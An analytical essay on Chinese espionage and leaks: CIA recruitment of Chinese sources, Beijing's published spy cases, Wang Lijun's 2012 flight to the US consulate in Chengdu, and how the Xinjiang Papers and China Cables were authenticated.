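The MSS also became better at tracking Americans abroad. By about 2010 the Chinese services had built databases of flights and passengers. Hackers then stole the personnel records of 21.5 million people from the US government's Office of Personnel Management. From around 2013 Chinese officers were identifying undercover CIA staff in Africa and Europe, sometimes as soon as they had passed passport control. American officials believed, without firm proof, that the stolen data had helped make these identifications possible. This was a serious problem for the CIA, which had been meeting Chinese sources in countries where Chinese companies and officials were arriving in large numbers. One former official told Foreign Policy that the agency could get to them in Djibouti but not in Beijing.

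### Rebuilding, and advertising for spies

By 2013 the FBI and the CIA had concluded that China was no longer finding their sources so easily, though the officials who spoke to the New York Times did not explain why. CIA officers in China went back to older methods, including secret meetings in person. Ten years later William Burns, then the CIA's director, said at a conference in Aspen, Colorado, that "we've made progress" in rebuilding the agency's human sources. The South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese foreign ministry responded by promising "all necessary measures" to protect national security.

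The CIA has also advertised for sources. In October 2024 it posted instructions in Chinese on how to contact it safely. On 1 May 2025 it released two short films aimed at Chinese officials, which played on the fear that anyone in the Party could be purged next. Beijing said it would crack down on "infiltration and sabotage". Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) found that many Chinese people were unimpressed. Their reaction is weak evidence of whether the films worked, because an official who was tempted would be taking a risk by saying so on social media.

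Geo News' *CIA publishes recruitment video seeking informants from China* reported that another video in January 2026 repeated the instructions and warned viewers about surveillance. The February film about a disillusioned army officer came out less than three weeks after Beijing announced its inquiry into General Zhang Youxia. ClearanceJobs, a trade website for Americans with security clearances, counted the film as the fifth video aimed at China since 2025 and noted that Zhang's fall had left many mid-level officers without a protector.

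"The videos are working, and their wall isn't perfect," a CIA official told Cohen (2026), in *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video*. The official claimed that the videos had led to new sources inside China. A month later The Washington Times (2026) wrote that it was not known whether they had recruited any members of the Party or the army. The CIA would have good reason to claim success even if few people had replied. A potential source is more likely to write if he thinks others have done so safely, and the claim might also lead the MSS to waste time investigating loyal officials. Outsiders can reasonably believe that the CIA has some sources in China again, but they cannot know how many there are or how senior they are.

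The first contact is also risky. Some American officials concluded from the losses of 2010 to 2012 that internet-based systems can never be relied on to protect a source, because encryption that is safe today may fail later. Volunteers who follow the videos' instructions make first contact through such a system, though this at least spares them from walking into an embassy in view of Chinese guards.

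In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that companies, rather than governments and armies, now hold much of the information the agency needs, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times article, reported that he considered Chinese firms in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported Beijing's angry reply. Ellis also said that the CIA was hiring its largest class of operations officers in 20 years.

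### The cases that Beijing publishes

Chinese announcements offer some evidence that insiders still sell secrets. The authorities usually give only a surname and do not always name the foreign country. The table shows what they have said about seven cases.

| Published | Person | Post and access | Stated motive | Duration | How caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Huang Yu | Technician at a cipher institute | Grievance and money | 2002 to 2011 | Frequent trips abroad raised suspicion |
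| August 2023 | Zeng | Employee of a military industrial group | Money and emigration; emotional dependence | Not stated | Not stated |
| June 2024 | Wang and his wife, Zhou | Central state agency; Wang had a "core confidential role" | Money; Wang put pressure on Zhou | Contact began after 2015 course | "Careful investigation" |
| March 2025 | Liu | Former engineer at a research institute | Grievance and debts | Not stated | Not stated |
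| June 2026 | Zhang | Defence researcher who had worked on a classified project | Consulting fees | Not stated | Reported himself |
| August 2026 | Another Zhang | Core employee of an arms-trading company | Money | Not stated | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Ma | Ministry employee, once posted abroad | Blackmail and money | "Extended period" | Not stated |

Huang's case was the most damaging, if the official account is right. State television reported that he contacted a foreign service over the internet and sold it about 150,000 documents for some $700,000. After his institute dismissed him, he kept supplying material he got through his wife and brother-in-law, who also worked with secrets. A court sentenced him to death, and both relatives went to prison. Cipher secrets are especially valuable because they can help a foreign service read other people's messages.

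According to the MSS, Liu copied secret files before resigning from his institute, lost money on investments and offered the files to a foreign service. The service bought some of them cheaply and then broke off contact, so he travelled to several countries looking for other buyers. He, too, was sentenced to death.

Most of the other stories begin with a friendly foreigner. Global Times reported that a woman called Kailin approached Ma while he was working abroad, supposedly to practise languages. He told her about his institution's staff and operations and gave her its internal telephone directory. Her colleague then threatened to report Ma's past illegal activities to the Chinese authorities unless he joined their service. Ma signed an agreement, took a monthly payment and kept sending intelligence through a website after he returned to China. The court counted nine top secret and 26 secret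 items among his more than 100 reports. His payments came to roughly 10,000 yuan ($1,500) per report.

A diplomat calling himself Lucas first paid Zhang, the arms trader, several hundred dollars to translate a few pages, then asked what equipment his company imported, and eventually got paper contracts from him. Zhang allegedly earned tens of thousands of dollars from Lucas. A second country recruited Zhang separately, after creating trouble over his visa and sending an embassy employee to help, Global Times reported. The defence researcher who reported himself also began with innocent-looking work. His "consultants" moved from academic questions to ones about his old classified project, and he became suspicious when they asked about core components of a piece of equipment, according to Global Times.

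The two earlier cases also involved recruitment abroad. Zeng was studying in Italy when a CIA officer called Seth took Zeng to dinners and the opera, according to an MSS notice reported by TRT World. Wang met officers of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, while he was studying in Britain, and they directed him to go home and collect intelligence. These cases fit the CIA officials' statements that Chinese targets were easier to reach in other countries. Recruitment abroad also helps explain why Beijing requires so many officials to get permission before they travel.

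### How far to trust the notices

The MSS and the secrecy administration publish these cases to frighten officials and teach them to spot a recruiter. In most of them, a clever foreigner corrupts a weak employee, and the state catches the employee. Cases of people who spied because they hated the Party would be less useful as lessons, so the table may underrepresent that motive.

The dates of publication can also mislead. The MSS published Zeng's case in August 2023, weeks after Burns spoke about rebuilding the CIA's sources and after China's wider espionage law came into force, but did not say when Zeng had spied. It accused Wang and Zhou during several months of spying allegations between China and Western governments, as TRT World noted. A cluster of notices may therefore reflect a publicity campaign or a diplomatic quarrel rather than a rise in spying.

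These accounts are much harder to check than the case against Lee. His lawyers could challenge the evidence in open court, and reporters could learn that prosecutors had no direct proof he had passed on secrets. The notice about Ma leaves out his full name, his ministry and whether he had a lawyer who disputed anything.

Even so, Beijing probably did not invent all of these people. The notices somewhat embarrass the state by revealing that foreign services had agents in a cipher institute, a central state agency and the arms trade. Beijing is more likely to have exaggerated details than to have made up spies entirely. It also almost never discloses how investigators found the spy, as one would expect if the MSS wanted to protect its methods. Readers therefore cannot tell from the notices whether the ministry caught people through surveillance, tips from colleagues or a source inside a foreign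 service.

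## Wang Lijun in the US consulate in Chengdu, February 2012

On 6 February 2012, Wang Lijun walked into the American consulate in Chengdu and asked for protection. He was a vice-mayor of Chongqing, in south-west China, and had run the city's police until a few days earlier. He told the diplomats that the wife of his boss, Bo Xilai, had murdered a British businessman. After more than 30 hours he left the consulate in the custody of the central government, and state security officers accompanied him to Beijing.

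### Bo Xilai's police chief

Bo was Chongqing's Party secretary, the most powerful post in the city, and a member of the Politburo. He hoped to join its Standing Committee at the Party congress later in 2012. Wang had become known for fighting gangs in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, where Bo became governor in 2001. Bo moved to Chongqing in 2007, and Wang became its police chief the following June, according to the South China Morning Post's *The rise and fall of Chongqing police chief Wang Lijun*. Wang's campaign against organised crime made both men popular, although lawyers accused him of using torture to get confessions. A local police source told the newspaper that Wang lived on the fifteenth floor of police headquarters and never used an assigned police car, perhaps because he feared revenge. Gang bosses had supposedly offered 6 million yuan (nearly $1 million) to have him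 killed.

The businessman, Neil Heywood, had known Bo's family for more than a decade and had helped arrange their son's education abroad. According to the official Chinese account, Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, poisoned Heywood in a Chongqing hotel on 13 November 2011. She and Wang had talked the day before about framing him for drug offences. According to a New York Times report reproduced in MCLC List's *Wang Lijun trial*, people who attended her trial heard that she had also asked Wang to help kill Heywood during a fake drug arrest, and that Wang had refused.

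Gu told Wang about the murder the next day. He secretly recorded her but assured her that she would not be implicated. Four senior police officers then invented a story that Heywood had drunk himself to death, and Wang went along with it. He gave Gu the surveillance video that showed she had been Heywood's last visitor. By the time he reported the murder, he had helped hide it for more than two months, and he had reason to fear both Bo and prosecution.

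### From the quarrel to the consulate

Gu and Wang fell out, and in late December Wang learned that four of his aides had been illegally detained. On 28 January 2012 he told Bo that Gu was a suspect in Heywood's death. Bo slapped him in the face, as a deputy police chief who was in the room later confirmed. Wang reopened the murder investigation the next day. On 2 February the city government announced that he no longer ran the police and would oversee education and environmental affairs instead. Investigators then began investigating three more of his aides.

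The Party's internal report gave a different cause for the quarrel. According to passages translated in the Washington Free Beacon's *Defection Denied*, Wang told Bo on 28 January that police investigators had found corruption in Bo's family. Wang may have raised both the corruption and Heywood's death. But when officials heard the report in March, Beijing had not yet publicly accused Gu of murder, so the Party had a reason to leave Heywood out.

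Wang noticed he was under surveillance. According to foreign press reports summarised by the South China Morning Post, he took sick leave and went to see a psychologist on 6 February. He left his mobile phone at the hospital to mislead anyone tracking it, took another with a new SIM card, disguised himself as an old woman and got into a car a police colleague had arranged. Nobody has confirmed the disguise. British media reported that he had asked British officials for a meeting hours before he drove to the US consulate.

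Wang entered the consulate in the afternoon, according to the Party report, or in the evening, according to American officials. State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland said he had requested the meeting "in his capacity as vice mayor" (Los Angeles Times, *Former police chief in Chinese boomtown disappears*, 2012). According to the official Chinese trial account, he began by discussing the environment, education, and science and technology, and only then said that his life was in danger. Much of this belonged to the job Bo had just given him, so the excuse was plausible.

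### Inside the building and outside it

The consulate had roughly 30 American staff, who mostly dealt with visas and trade. The consul general was away, so his subordinates had to handle Wang. *Frenzied Hours for U.S. on Fate of a China Insider* (Myers and Landler, 2012) reports that they alerted the embassy in Beijing, which alerted Washington. Wang was agitated and rambled about power and corruption. "Not everything was coherent, as you would expect," a congressional official said, though he thought Wang had provided some good insights.

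Chinese police surrounded the consulate within hours. The Washington Free Beacon's later article *Clinton Turned Away High-Level Chinese Defector to Assist Beijing Leaders* suggested that the consulate's Chinese employees had informed on Wang or that Chinese services had intercepted its communications. Neither is proven. The Americans let Wang telephone officials in Beijing who he hoped would help him, so the central government could have learned from him that he was there.

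Many of the police had come from Chongqing, several hours away and outside their jurisdiction. They were a danger to Wang because they were loyal to the man he was accusing. A US congressional commission described a stand-off between them and unidentified security personnel who answered to the central government. The American embassy said at the time that the consulate had never been under threat, but in 2013 Hillary Clinton, who had been secretary of state during the incident, called it "a very dangerous situation".

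Boxun, a dissident website, quoted Huang Qifan, then Chongqing's mayor, as saying that Bo had told him to get Wang back at any cost, including by force against the consulate. No better source supports the quotation. Huang kept his job after Bo's fall and quickly disowned him. In October 2026 the Party's discipline investigators opened an inquiry into Huang, as The Straits Times' *Former right-hand man of purged Chongqing chief Bo Xilai under probe* reported. The short official statement in Global Times' *Former Chongqing mayor Huang Qifan under investigation* (2026) does not mention Chengdu.

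According to the Party report, Wang agreed on the evening of 7 February to leave the consulate, after talking face to face with an official sent by the Central Committee. He flew to Beijing on 8 February on the same flight as Qiu Jin, a vice minister of state security. Press accounts say he stayed in the consulate for between 10 and 36 hours. Ten hours cannot be right if he went in on the 6th and was still there the following evening. He could have agreed to leave in the evening and walked out after midnight, which would explain why some officials counted 30 hours and others 36.

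In March a Chongqing government spokesman said Wang had left the consulate only after "earnest and patient persuasion" from three top Chongqing officials, with some help from the central government. This is hard to believe, since Wang had fled from Chongqing's leaders. American officials said Wang himself had arranged for someone from a Beijing ministry to escort him past the local police.

### Five versions of one request

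The accounts disagree most about whether Wang formally applied for asylum.

| Account | Date | Asylum | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party's internal report | March 2012 | He asked for it and filled in a form at the Americans' request | He entered without permission and left voluntarily |
| US officials, to Myers and Landler | April 2012 | Diplomats headed off a formal application | They protected him from Bo's police |
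| Unnamed US officials, to the Washington Free Beacon | Spring 2012 | He appealed for it and Washington refused | The vice president's office feared for Xi's visit |
| Chinese state media on the trial | September 2012 | He asked for shelter and filled in an application | He was an official who knew state secrets |
| Hillary Clinton | October 2013 | He met none of the legal grounds | He wanted to get the truth to Beijing |

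The Party report itself leaked. The Central Committee circulated it to officials on 16 March, the day after Bo lost his post in Chongqing, and Boxun soon posted a recording of someone reading it aloud in Sichuan dialect. A researcher at a ministry-level institute and a Chongqing official whose colleagues had heard the reading confirmed the contents to the New York Times, according to China Digital Times' *Report Confirms Wang Lijun Sought Asylum* (2012). The Party routinely passes messages to its members through such readings, which are hard to keep secret. The confirmation shows that the report was real but doesn't establish that it was accurate.

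Beijing and Washington both had an interest in how Wang's request was described. An asylum form made it easy to convict him of defection, while the Americans could more easily deny turning away an applicant if he had never formally applied. Wang probably did fill in a form, because two Chinese accounts six months apart say he did and the American denials were vague. But American law does not allow asylum applications from inside a consulate, so diplomats could honestly have believed the form had no legal effect.

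Clinton's account leaves out the order of events. She told an audience at Chatham House, a London think tank, that Wang "kept saying that he wanted to get the truth to Beijing" and that the Americans arranged it, according to the BBC's *Hillary Clinton*. Wang would not have needed an asylum form if that were all he wanted. He more likely asked the Americans for protection first and turned to Beijing when he realised that he could not stay. Nuland's statement that he left "of his own volition" is true only in a narrow sense, since he could only choose between Bo's police and Beijing's.

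### The papers he would not hand over

Wang brought documents but did not give them to the Americans, officials told Myers and Landler. The officials did not know what the documents contained, though one described technical accounts of police investigations in Chongqing. Other officials later told the Washington Free Beacon that Wang had also claimed to hold internal Party and government documents, and had hinted that he would arrange for their release if Bo's police caught him. The same officials said he was carrying several hundred thousand dollars in cash. The claim about the cash needs better evidence, because it appeared four years later, during an American election campaign, in an article hostile to Clinton.

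His refusal makes sense if he was using the papers to bargain. Once the Americans had copies, they would have had less reason to help him, and Beijing would have had more reason to charge him with espionage. He must have taken the papers with him when he left or arranged for somebody else to keep them, but it is not publicly known which. There is also no public evidence that he brought the recording of Gu to Chengdu. Chinese prosecutors used it at her trial that August, so Beijing had obtained it by then.

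Wang gave the Americans a spoken account of Heywood's death. He had not seen the murder but had heard about it from the killer, Gu. Chinese courts later convicted her, which supports the main point of his account, although those courts answer to the Party and much of the evidence against her came from Wang himself.

### Why the consulate could not keep him

International law forbids Chinese police to enter a consulate without permission, but it does not give diplomats the right to drive a Chinese citizen to the airport. Someone who takes refuge in a diplomatic mission is therefore safe only while he stays inside, and he needs the host government's agreement to leave the country.

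The United States grants asylum only to people who are in the country or at its border. According to *U.S. Saw Top Cop as Risky Asylum Candidate* (Solomon and Barrett, 2012), a US mission abroad may offer temporary refuge to someone in imminent danger of physical harm, but not to someone who only wants to emigrate or escape local criminal law, or whose presence endangers the post. The State Department can also tell the mission to refuse. A leaked 2009 cable instructed diplomats to warn walk-ins that they could not promise safe passage out of the country.

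Wang's record also counted against him, because American law denies asylum to people who have taken part in persecuting others. The State Department believed he had enforced some of Bo's most controversial policies. "This was a policy enforcer for a governor, not some freedom fighter," a senior official said. The Washington Free Beacon objected that the government's own instructions listed police officers and Party officials among the walk-ins who might approach a mission. But a person can be valuable to an intelligence service without qualifying for asylum.

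But the same cable mentioned a rarely used power to let people of special interest into the United States without granting them asylum. Washington could have tried to use it if it had wanted Wang badly enough, though it would still have had to get him out of China.

Two dissidents had more success than Wang in seeking American protection. Fang Lizhi entered the US embassy in Beijing after the army's attack on the Tiananmen protesters in June 1989 and stayed for about a year, until China let him leave, officially for medical treatment. In April 2012, two months after Wang's visit, the blind legal activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest, and Clinton decided to send people to bring him to the embassy. Chen first agreed to remain in China, changed his mind after leaving the embassy, and eventually travelled to America to study. Both men were well-known victims of repression, so presidents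 and diplomats were willing to quarrel with Beijing over them, but they still needed Beijing's consent to leave China.

Xi Jinping, China's vice president and expected next leader, was due in Washington a week after Wang's stay at the consulate, as the guest of Vice President Joe Biden. People briefed on the case told Myers and Landler that the State Department had made the decision about Wang after informing senior White House officials. The Washington Free Beacon article *Defection Denied* cited unnamed officials who described a sharp dispute. They said Michael Posner, the State Department's senior human rights official, argued for getting Wang out of China, but Biden's national security adviser, Antony Blinken, prevailed because he feared that Beijing would cancel Xi's trip. Administration officials said President Obama heard about the case only after Wang had left.

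Xi's visit probably made US officials want a quick solution, whoever made the final decision. But it may not have changed the outcome, since even without the visit the consulate would have been surrounded and Wang would have had a bad record.

### Whether Washington lost a valuable source

Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked in February for all the government's records on the case and said the administration might have turned away a "high-value intelligence source". Kenneth deGraffenreid, an intelligence director in the Reagan White House, later said Wang would have been "pure gold" because Washington had so few sources in the Chinese government. He pointed out that Washington had accepted Soviet bloc intelligence officers despite what they had done in their careers.

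Wang knew things that an intelligence service would want. He had run the police in a major city and had been close to a Politburo member's household. He could have described how police watch foreigners and which officials were corrupt. But most of his access was local, and nothing public suggests that he knew about weapons programmes or had Yu Qiangsheng's knowledge of operations abroad.

The critics also had to explain how Wang would have got out of China. Yu left through Hong Kong in a planned operation, and the missile specialist of 1995 was already outside China when he approached the CIA. Wang had no plan that the Americans knew of, and he drove to a building that Chinese officers watched. Some former officials told the Washington Free Beacon that the CIA could have smuggled him out if it had kept his arrival secret. John Tkacik, a former State Department specialist on China, thought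 this had become impossible once Chinese security knew where Wang was. He argued instead that the diplomats should have kept Wang longer and asked him more. This is the better argument, because questioning him did not require an escape route. Keeping him longer, however, would have meant holding him behind a police cordon while Xi was in Washington.

Gordon Chang, a writer on Chinese affairs, accepted that the US had sound grounds for refusing Wang but worried that the refusal would discourage other officials from approaching the Americans. Nobody can know how many stayed away, but the fear is reasonable, especially since China was already arresting and killing the CIA's agents that year.

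### What the visit did to Chinese politics

Photographs of the police outside the consulate spread on Chinese social media, and censors deleted them. On 8 February the Chongqing government announced that Wang was receiving "vacation-style treatment" for stress and overwork. Outsiders therefore knew within two days that something serious had happened, but Britain's request that China investigate Heywood's death did not become public until late March, and state media did not name Gu as a suspect in his murder until 10 April.

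At the national legislature's meeting in March, Bo said he had picked the wrong man in Wang, and he praised the sacrifices of his wife, Gu. Premier Wen Jiabao publicly told Chongqing's leaders to reflect on the incident, and the next day the Party removed Bo as the city's Party secretary. In August a court gave Gu a suspended death sentence, which usually becomes life in prison. Bo received a life sentence in 2013 for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power.

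Wang was tried in Chengdu. The court heard the charges of defection and abuse of power behind closed doors on 17 September 2012, and those of bribe-taking and "bending the law for selfish ends" the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bo Xilai scandal* (2012). It convicted him on all four charges and sentenced him to 15 years, according to Wong's *Police Chief in Chinese Murder Scandal Convicted and Sentenced to 15 Years* (2012). He did not appeal. Many observers thought the sentence lenient because the charges could have carried the death penalty, according to Caixin's *Wang Lijun Sentenced to 15 Years in Jail* (2012). The maximum for defection, however, was ten years. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, although investigators had looked into what he told the Americans. The most likely reason for the mild treatment is that Beijing needed him as a witness against Gu and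 Bo.

Zhou Yongkang, the Standing Committee member who oversaw the police and the MSS, fell more slowly. Rumours in March 2012 linked him to Bo and to a coup that never happened. He retired that autumn, investigators detained him in late 2013, and in 2015 a court jailed him for life for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. The connection with Wang is indirect. Zhou lost an ally when Bo was disgraced, but Xi had other reasons to pursue a man with his own network in the security services. A secrets charge against a purged leader is also weak evidence of a leak, and the same applies to the accusation against General Zhang Youxia.

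Wang's information had far more effect in Beijing than in Washington. The Americans saw it as a lurid crime in a provincial city, and Clinton wrote in her memoir that they "had no idea how explosive his story would prove". It gave Bo's rivals in the leadership a reason to remove him months before the congress that would choose the next Standing Committee. They might have found another reason, but Wang's flight made the affair hard to cover up. Bo might have been able to silence a police chief in Chongqing, but after Wang had spent a night with American diplomats, the central leaders had to assume that Washington knew about the murder, and London soon knew too.

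Nothing suggests that Wang had planned to spy for the Americans. He had served Bo loyally for years, helped to cover up a killing and fled only when Bo turned on him. An official in that position does not choose when to leave or what to copy, and he goes to whichever foreign building he can reach, which for Wang was a visa office with no consul general.

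## The Xinjiang Papers and the China Cables, 2019

Unlike Wang Lijun, who kept his papers from the Americans, the insiders behind two leaks in 2019 released documents and stayed anonymous. On 16 November, the New York Times published the Xinjiang Papers, about 400 pages that it said came from a member of the Chinese political establishment. Eight days later, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which shares large leaks among newspapers and broadcasters, published the China Cables, 24 pages that exiled Uyghurs had passed on. The Papers mainly record what leaders told officials, while the Cables contain working orders for detention camps and the police.

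### The detention campaign

Riots in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities. In 2016 the Party appointed Chen Quanguo to run the region. From 2017 the authorities sent Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims to guarded camps without trial. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates of up to one million detainees, out of 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who analysed both leaks, estimated that between 900,000 and 1.8 million people had spent time in the camps, according to The Diplomat's *Smuggling Out the Truth*.

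Beijing kept the camps secret at first. From late 2017 journalists and academics located them using satellite images, government procurement documents and witnesses' accounts. In October 2018 Xinjiang's governor, Shohrat Zakir, acknowledged what he called vocational training institutions. Outsiders knew about the camps at least a year before either leak appeared, but they had not seen the orders for running them.

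### The Xinjiang Papers

The New York Times' source hoped that publication would stop leaders, including Xi Jinping, from "escaping culpability" for the detentions, NDTV reported. The collection runs to 403 pages, and Radio Free Asia's *Newly Leaked Official Chinese Documents Include Operating Manual For Xinjiang Internment Camps* noted that it was unclear how the pages had been selected. They include four private speeches by Xi, internal memos and records of investigations into officials, according to The China Project's *Xi Jinping on Xinjiang in leaked documents* (2019). One document gave officials answers for children whose parents had disappeared, and repeated the phrase "no need to worry".

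After militants killed 31 people at a railway station in 2014, Xi told officials to show "absolutely no mercy" in a struggle against terrorism and separatism. Chen later distributed Xi's speeches to justify the crackdown and ordered officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". But Mother Jones' *The New York Times Just Published Leaked Documents Detailing China's Brutal Crackdown* pointed out that Xi did not explicitly call for mass detentions in the speeches. In one of them, he disagreed with people who wanted to restrict or eradicate Islam as a whole. The speeches are therefore stronger evidence that Xi demanded harshness than that he approved the camps in advance.

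The disciplinary records are better evidence of what Beijing wanted. Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents* summarises them as showing that the Party purged officials who gave the campaign too little support. Punishing officials for detaining too few people strongly suggests that the leadership approved of the detentions.

At first the New York Times put only 15 pages online, so readers had to trust its reporters on the rest. In September 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, received a 317-page set. Zenz and two academic reviewers compared it with what the newspaper had published and found a match. The BBC's *Leaked papers link top Chinese leaders to Uyghur crackdown* called the two sets identical, although the tribunal's set is 86 pages shorter. The match shows that the two sets have the same origin, but both could still be copies of a forgery.

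One of the reviewers, David Tobin, described the other checks in RUSI's *Peering into China's Decision-Making*. Zenz compared the papers with public documents, found published texts that quoted them, traced repeated terms across them and examined the official formatting. Tobin wrote that he would have refused to review the analysis without the originals, which the tribunal could not release without endangering the source. The published quotations are the best of these checks because officials had put them into print for their own purposes. A forger could have written speeches around those quotations, but he would have had to produce hundreds of pages without a mistake that specialists noticed.

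Zenz told the tribunal that Xi's speeches were top secret, according to Islam21c. But Tobin argued that so many officials had studied the material that nobody could identify the leaker from its contents. The Party has to circulate its leaders' instructions for thousands of officials to obey them, and any reader could leak them. The Party had the same problem in 2012, when someone recorded a reading of its internal report on Wang Lijun.

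In its first public response, China vowed that it would "never be soft" in Xinjiang, The Globe Post reported, and did not deny that the documents were real.

### The telegram on running the camps

The longest of the China Cables is a nine-page "telegram" of November 2017 from the Party's political and legal affairs commission for Xinjiang. Zhu Hailun, the region's deputy Party secretary and top security official, approved it. Its more than two dozen numbered guidelines address subjects ranging from earthquake safety to toilet breaks.

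Preventing escapes came first. ICIJ reported that staff had to double-lock dormitory doors, maintain guard posts, patrols and alarms, and control the "students" during lessons, meals, baths and medical treatment. Video cameras had to cover dormitories and classrooms without blind spots. Detainees could leave only for illness or other special circumstances, and only under escort.

Staff scored each detainee every month for "ideological transformation", study and obedience, and used the scores to help decide punishments, rewards, family visits and release. The camps also sorted detainees into three regimes, from general to very strict. Detainees were supposed to stay at least a year, then receive three to six months of vocational training and a job. After that, local police and judicial offices were to monitor them for another year.

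The commission also tried to keep the camps secret. It banned phones and cameras from the teaching and management areas and told staff that important data "should not be aggregated". Keeping records in separate offices limits what a single leak can expose, but it conflicts with the points system and the release procedure, which both depend on detailed files about each detainee.

### How the police platform chose people

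The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police data system that collects information about Xinjiang's residents and produces lists of people flagged as suspicious. Its sources include checkpoints, cameras with facial recognition, spyware on phones and devices that identify nearby phones and computers. Police officers enter more information through a mobile app. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the app and found prompts for a person's blood type, recent travel and household electricity readings. Local officers looked for the people on the IJOP's lists and decided whether to question, detain or release them.

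The China Cables include four bulletins from June 2017 about the platform, totaling 11 pages. They are numbers 2, 9, 14 and 20, so the leak contains only a fifth of the first twenty issues. The main figures come from three of the four bulletins.

| Bulletin | Group | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| No. 2 | People from Xinjiang with foreign nationality who had applied for Chinese visas | 1,535, of whom 75 were in China |
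| No. 2 | People who had applied for visas or other papers at Chinese embassies and consulates | 4,341 |
| No. 14 | People the platform listed as suspicious in one week | 24,412 |
| No. 14 | Those whom officials sent to camps that week | 15,683 |
| No. 14 | Those whom police formally arrested that week | 706 |
| No. 20 | Users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, whom police had to screen | Almost 2 million |

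Officials thus detained about two-thirds of the people on that week's list. The bulletin explained that police could not find some of the rest, that others had died and someone else was using their identity cards, and that students and government employees were "difficult to handle". Business Insider reported that, according to the Zapya documents, the authorities had identified 40,557 people through their activity on the app.

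Bulletin No. 2 told officials to send people returning from abroad to "concentrated education and training" if officials could not rule out terrorism, so they could detain people who had done nothing wrong. An officer who released someone took a risk that he could avoid by detaining them. Chinese embassies and consulates supplied the names of people who had come to them for documents.

It is less clear how much of this was artificial intelligence. James Mulvenon, an American expert on classified Chinese documents, called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that replaced human judgement. Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian, ICIJ's lead reporter on the Cables, told Tiezzi in *Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian* that she thought the authorities could have run the campaign without it, by the old method of rounding people up at home and at checkpoints. Her view is easier to defend, because nobody has published the platform's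 algorithm, and simple rules, such as "uses Zapya" or "has applied for a passport abroad", could also have produced long lists. The week's results also show that people still had to find the suspects and decide what to do with them.

### A ten-year sentence for talking at work

The last document is a 2018 court judgment from Qakilik county in southern Xinjiang. Unlike the telegram and the bulletins, it is in Uyghur and has no secrecy classification. Police detained the defendant in August 2017 for "inciting extreme thoughts", and prosecutors later added a charge of inciting ethnic hatred. He had urged his co-workers to pray, to avoid pornography and swearing, and not to socialise with people who did not pray, including Han Chinese "kafirs" (unbelievers). His lawyer asked for leniency because it was his first offence, but the court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

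This case went through a court, unlike those in the bulletins, in which people were sent to camps through the platform without trial.

### How the journalists checked the Cables

Mulvenon said the Chinese-language papers "adhere 100%" to every classified-document template he had seen. This match rules out a careless forgery, but a forger with one genuine telegram could have copied its layout. Mulvenon also worked for a contractor that served American government agencies, which gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss him.

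The telegram and the bulletins carry the middle grade, "secret" (机密). This grade is consistent with a regional commission as the sender and with a plan for running secret camps, which is modest evidence that the documents are authentic.

The signature is weaker evidence than it sounds. ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* states that two people who had seen Zhu's signature before were certain the handwriting was his. ICIJ's sources had spoken to these two people, but ICIJ itself apparently had not, and it did not publish their names or explain how they knew the signature. A comparison with papers that Zhu had signed in public would have been more convincing.

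The journalists and their partners also interviewed more than 40 Uyghurs in ten countries, according to ICIJ, and former detainees confirmed much of what the telegram described. Some details did not match. The telegram required a weekly phone call and a monthly video meeting with relatives, but many families abroad had heard nothing for months or years. It also set a minimum stay of a year, but Tursunay Ziavdun, a Uyghur woman who later reached Kazakhstan, said she had been in a camp for 11 months. Local officials may simply have ignored their orders. The mismatch is weak evidence that the telegram is genuine, since a forger who wanted to discredit China would have had no reason to add weekly calls or an order never to allow "abnormal deaths".

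Several intelligence sources also told ICIJ that the documents were authentic. They may have been able to compare the papers with intercepted or stolen originals, which would be the best test. Because they stayed anonymous and did not say how they reached their conclusion, it carries only limited weight.

After publication, Human Rights Watch studied how the platform had flagged people and found that using Zapya was one of the reasons, as ICIJ's *Uighur repression turbocharged by technology confidential documents show* reported. This agrees with Bulletin No. 20. In February 2020, researchers and reporters also published the Karakax List, a 137-page file on people from one county who had relatives abroad. Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, found the same one-year minimum and three camp regimes in it. The list came from the same insider as the Cables, so that agreement alone is weak evidence.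 But Zenz matched 337 of the people named in it with other records, including a surveillance company's leaked database and files from government websites, so a forger would have needed accurate details about hundreds of real people.

Together, the checks make it very likely that the Cables are authentic, though none would be enough alone. The evidence is stronger for the bulletins and the telegram than for the judgment, which experts could compare with fewer examples.

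### Testing Beijing's denial

The Chinese embassy in London called the Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that there were no detention camps in Xinjiang, that trainees at the vocational centres had full personal freedom and could go home regularly, and that no "documents or orders for the so-called 'detention camps'" existed.

The telegram could be genuine even if that last claim is literally true. Zhu's commission had called the places "vocational skills education and training centers", never detention camps, so an official could deny orders for "detention camps" without strictly lying about the document. The claim about freedom is harder to defend, because former detainees described locked dormitories and guards, and satellite images showed watchtowers and fences. Security features at three camps in Karakax county disappeared during the first half of 2019, according to Zenz,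 but an ordinary college would not have needed them.

Other parts of the state were more careful than the embassy. In December 2019 the Associated Press found that neither Xinjiang officials nor the foreign ministry had directly denied the documents' authenticity. Urumqi's Party chief called the reports "malicious smears and distortions", a complaint about journalists rather than a claim that the telegram was forged. Global Times accused Zenz and another scholar of working for an American intelligence agency. Zenz belongs to a strongly anti-communist foundation, which is a reason to scrutinize his interpretations, but his politics have no bearing on whether the document templates were correct, and he was not the only person who checked them.

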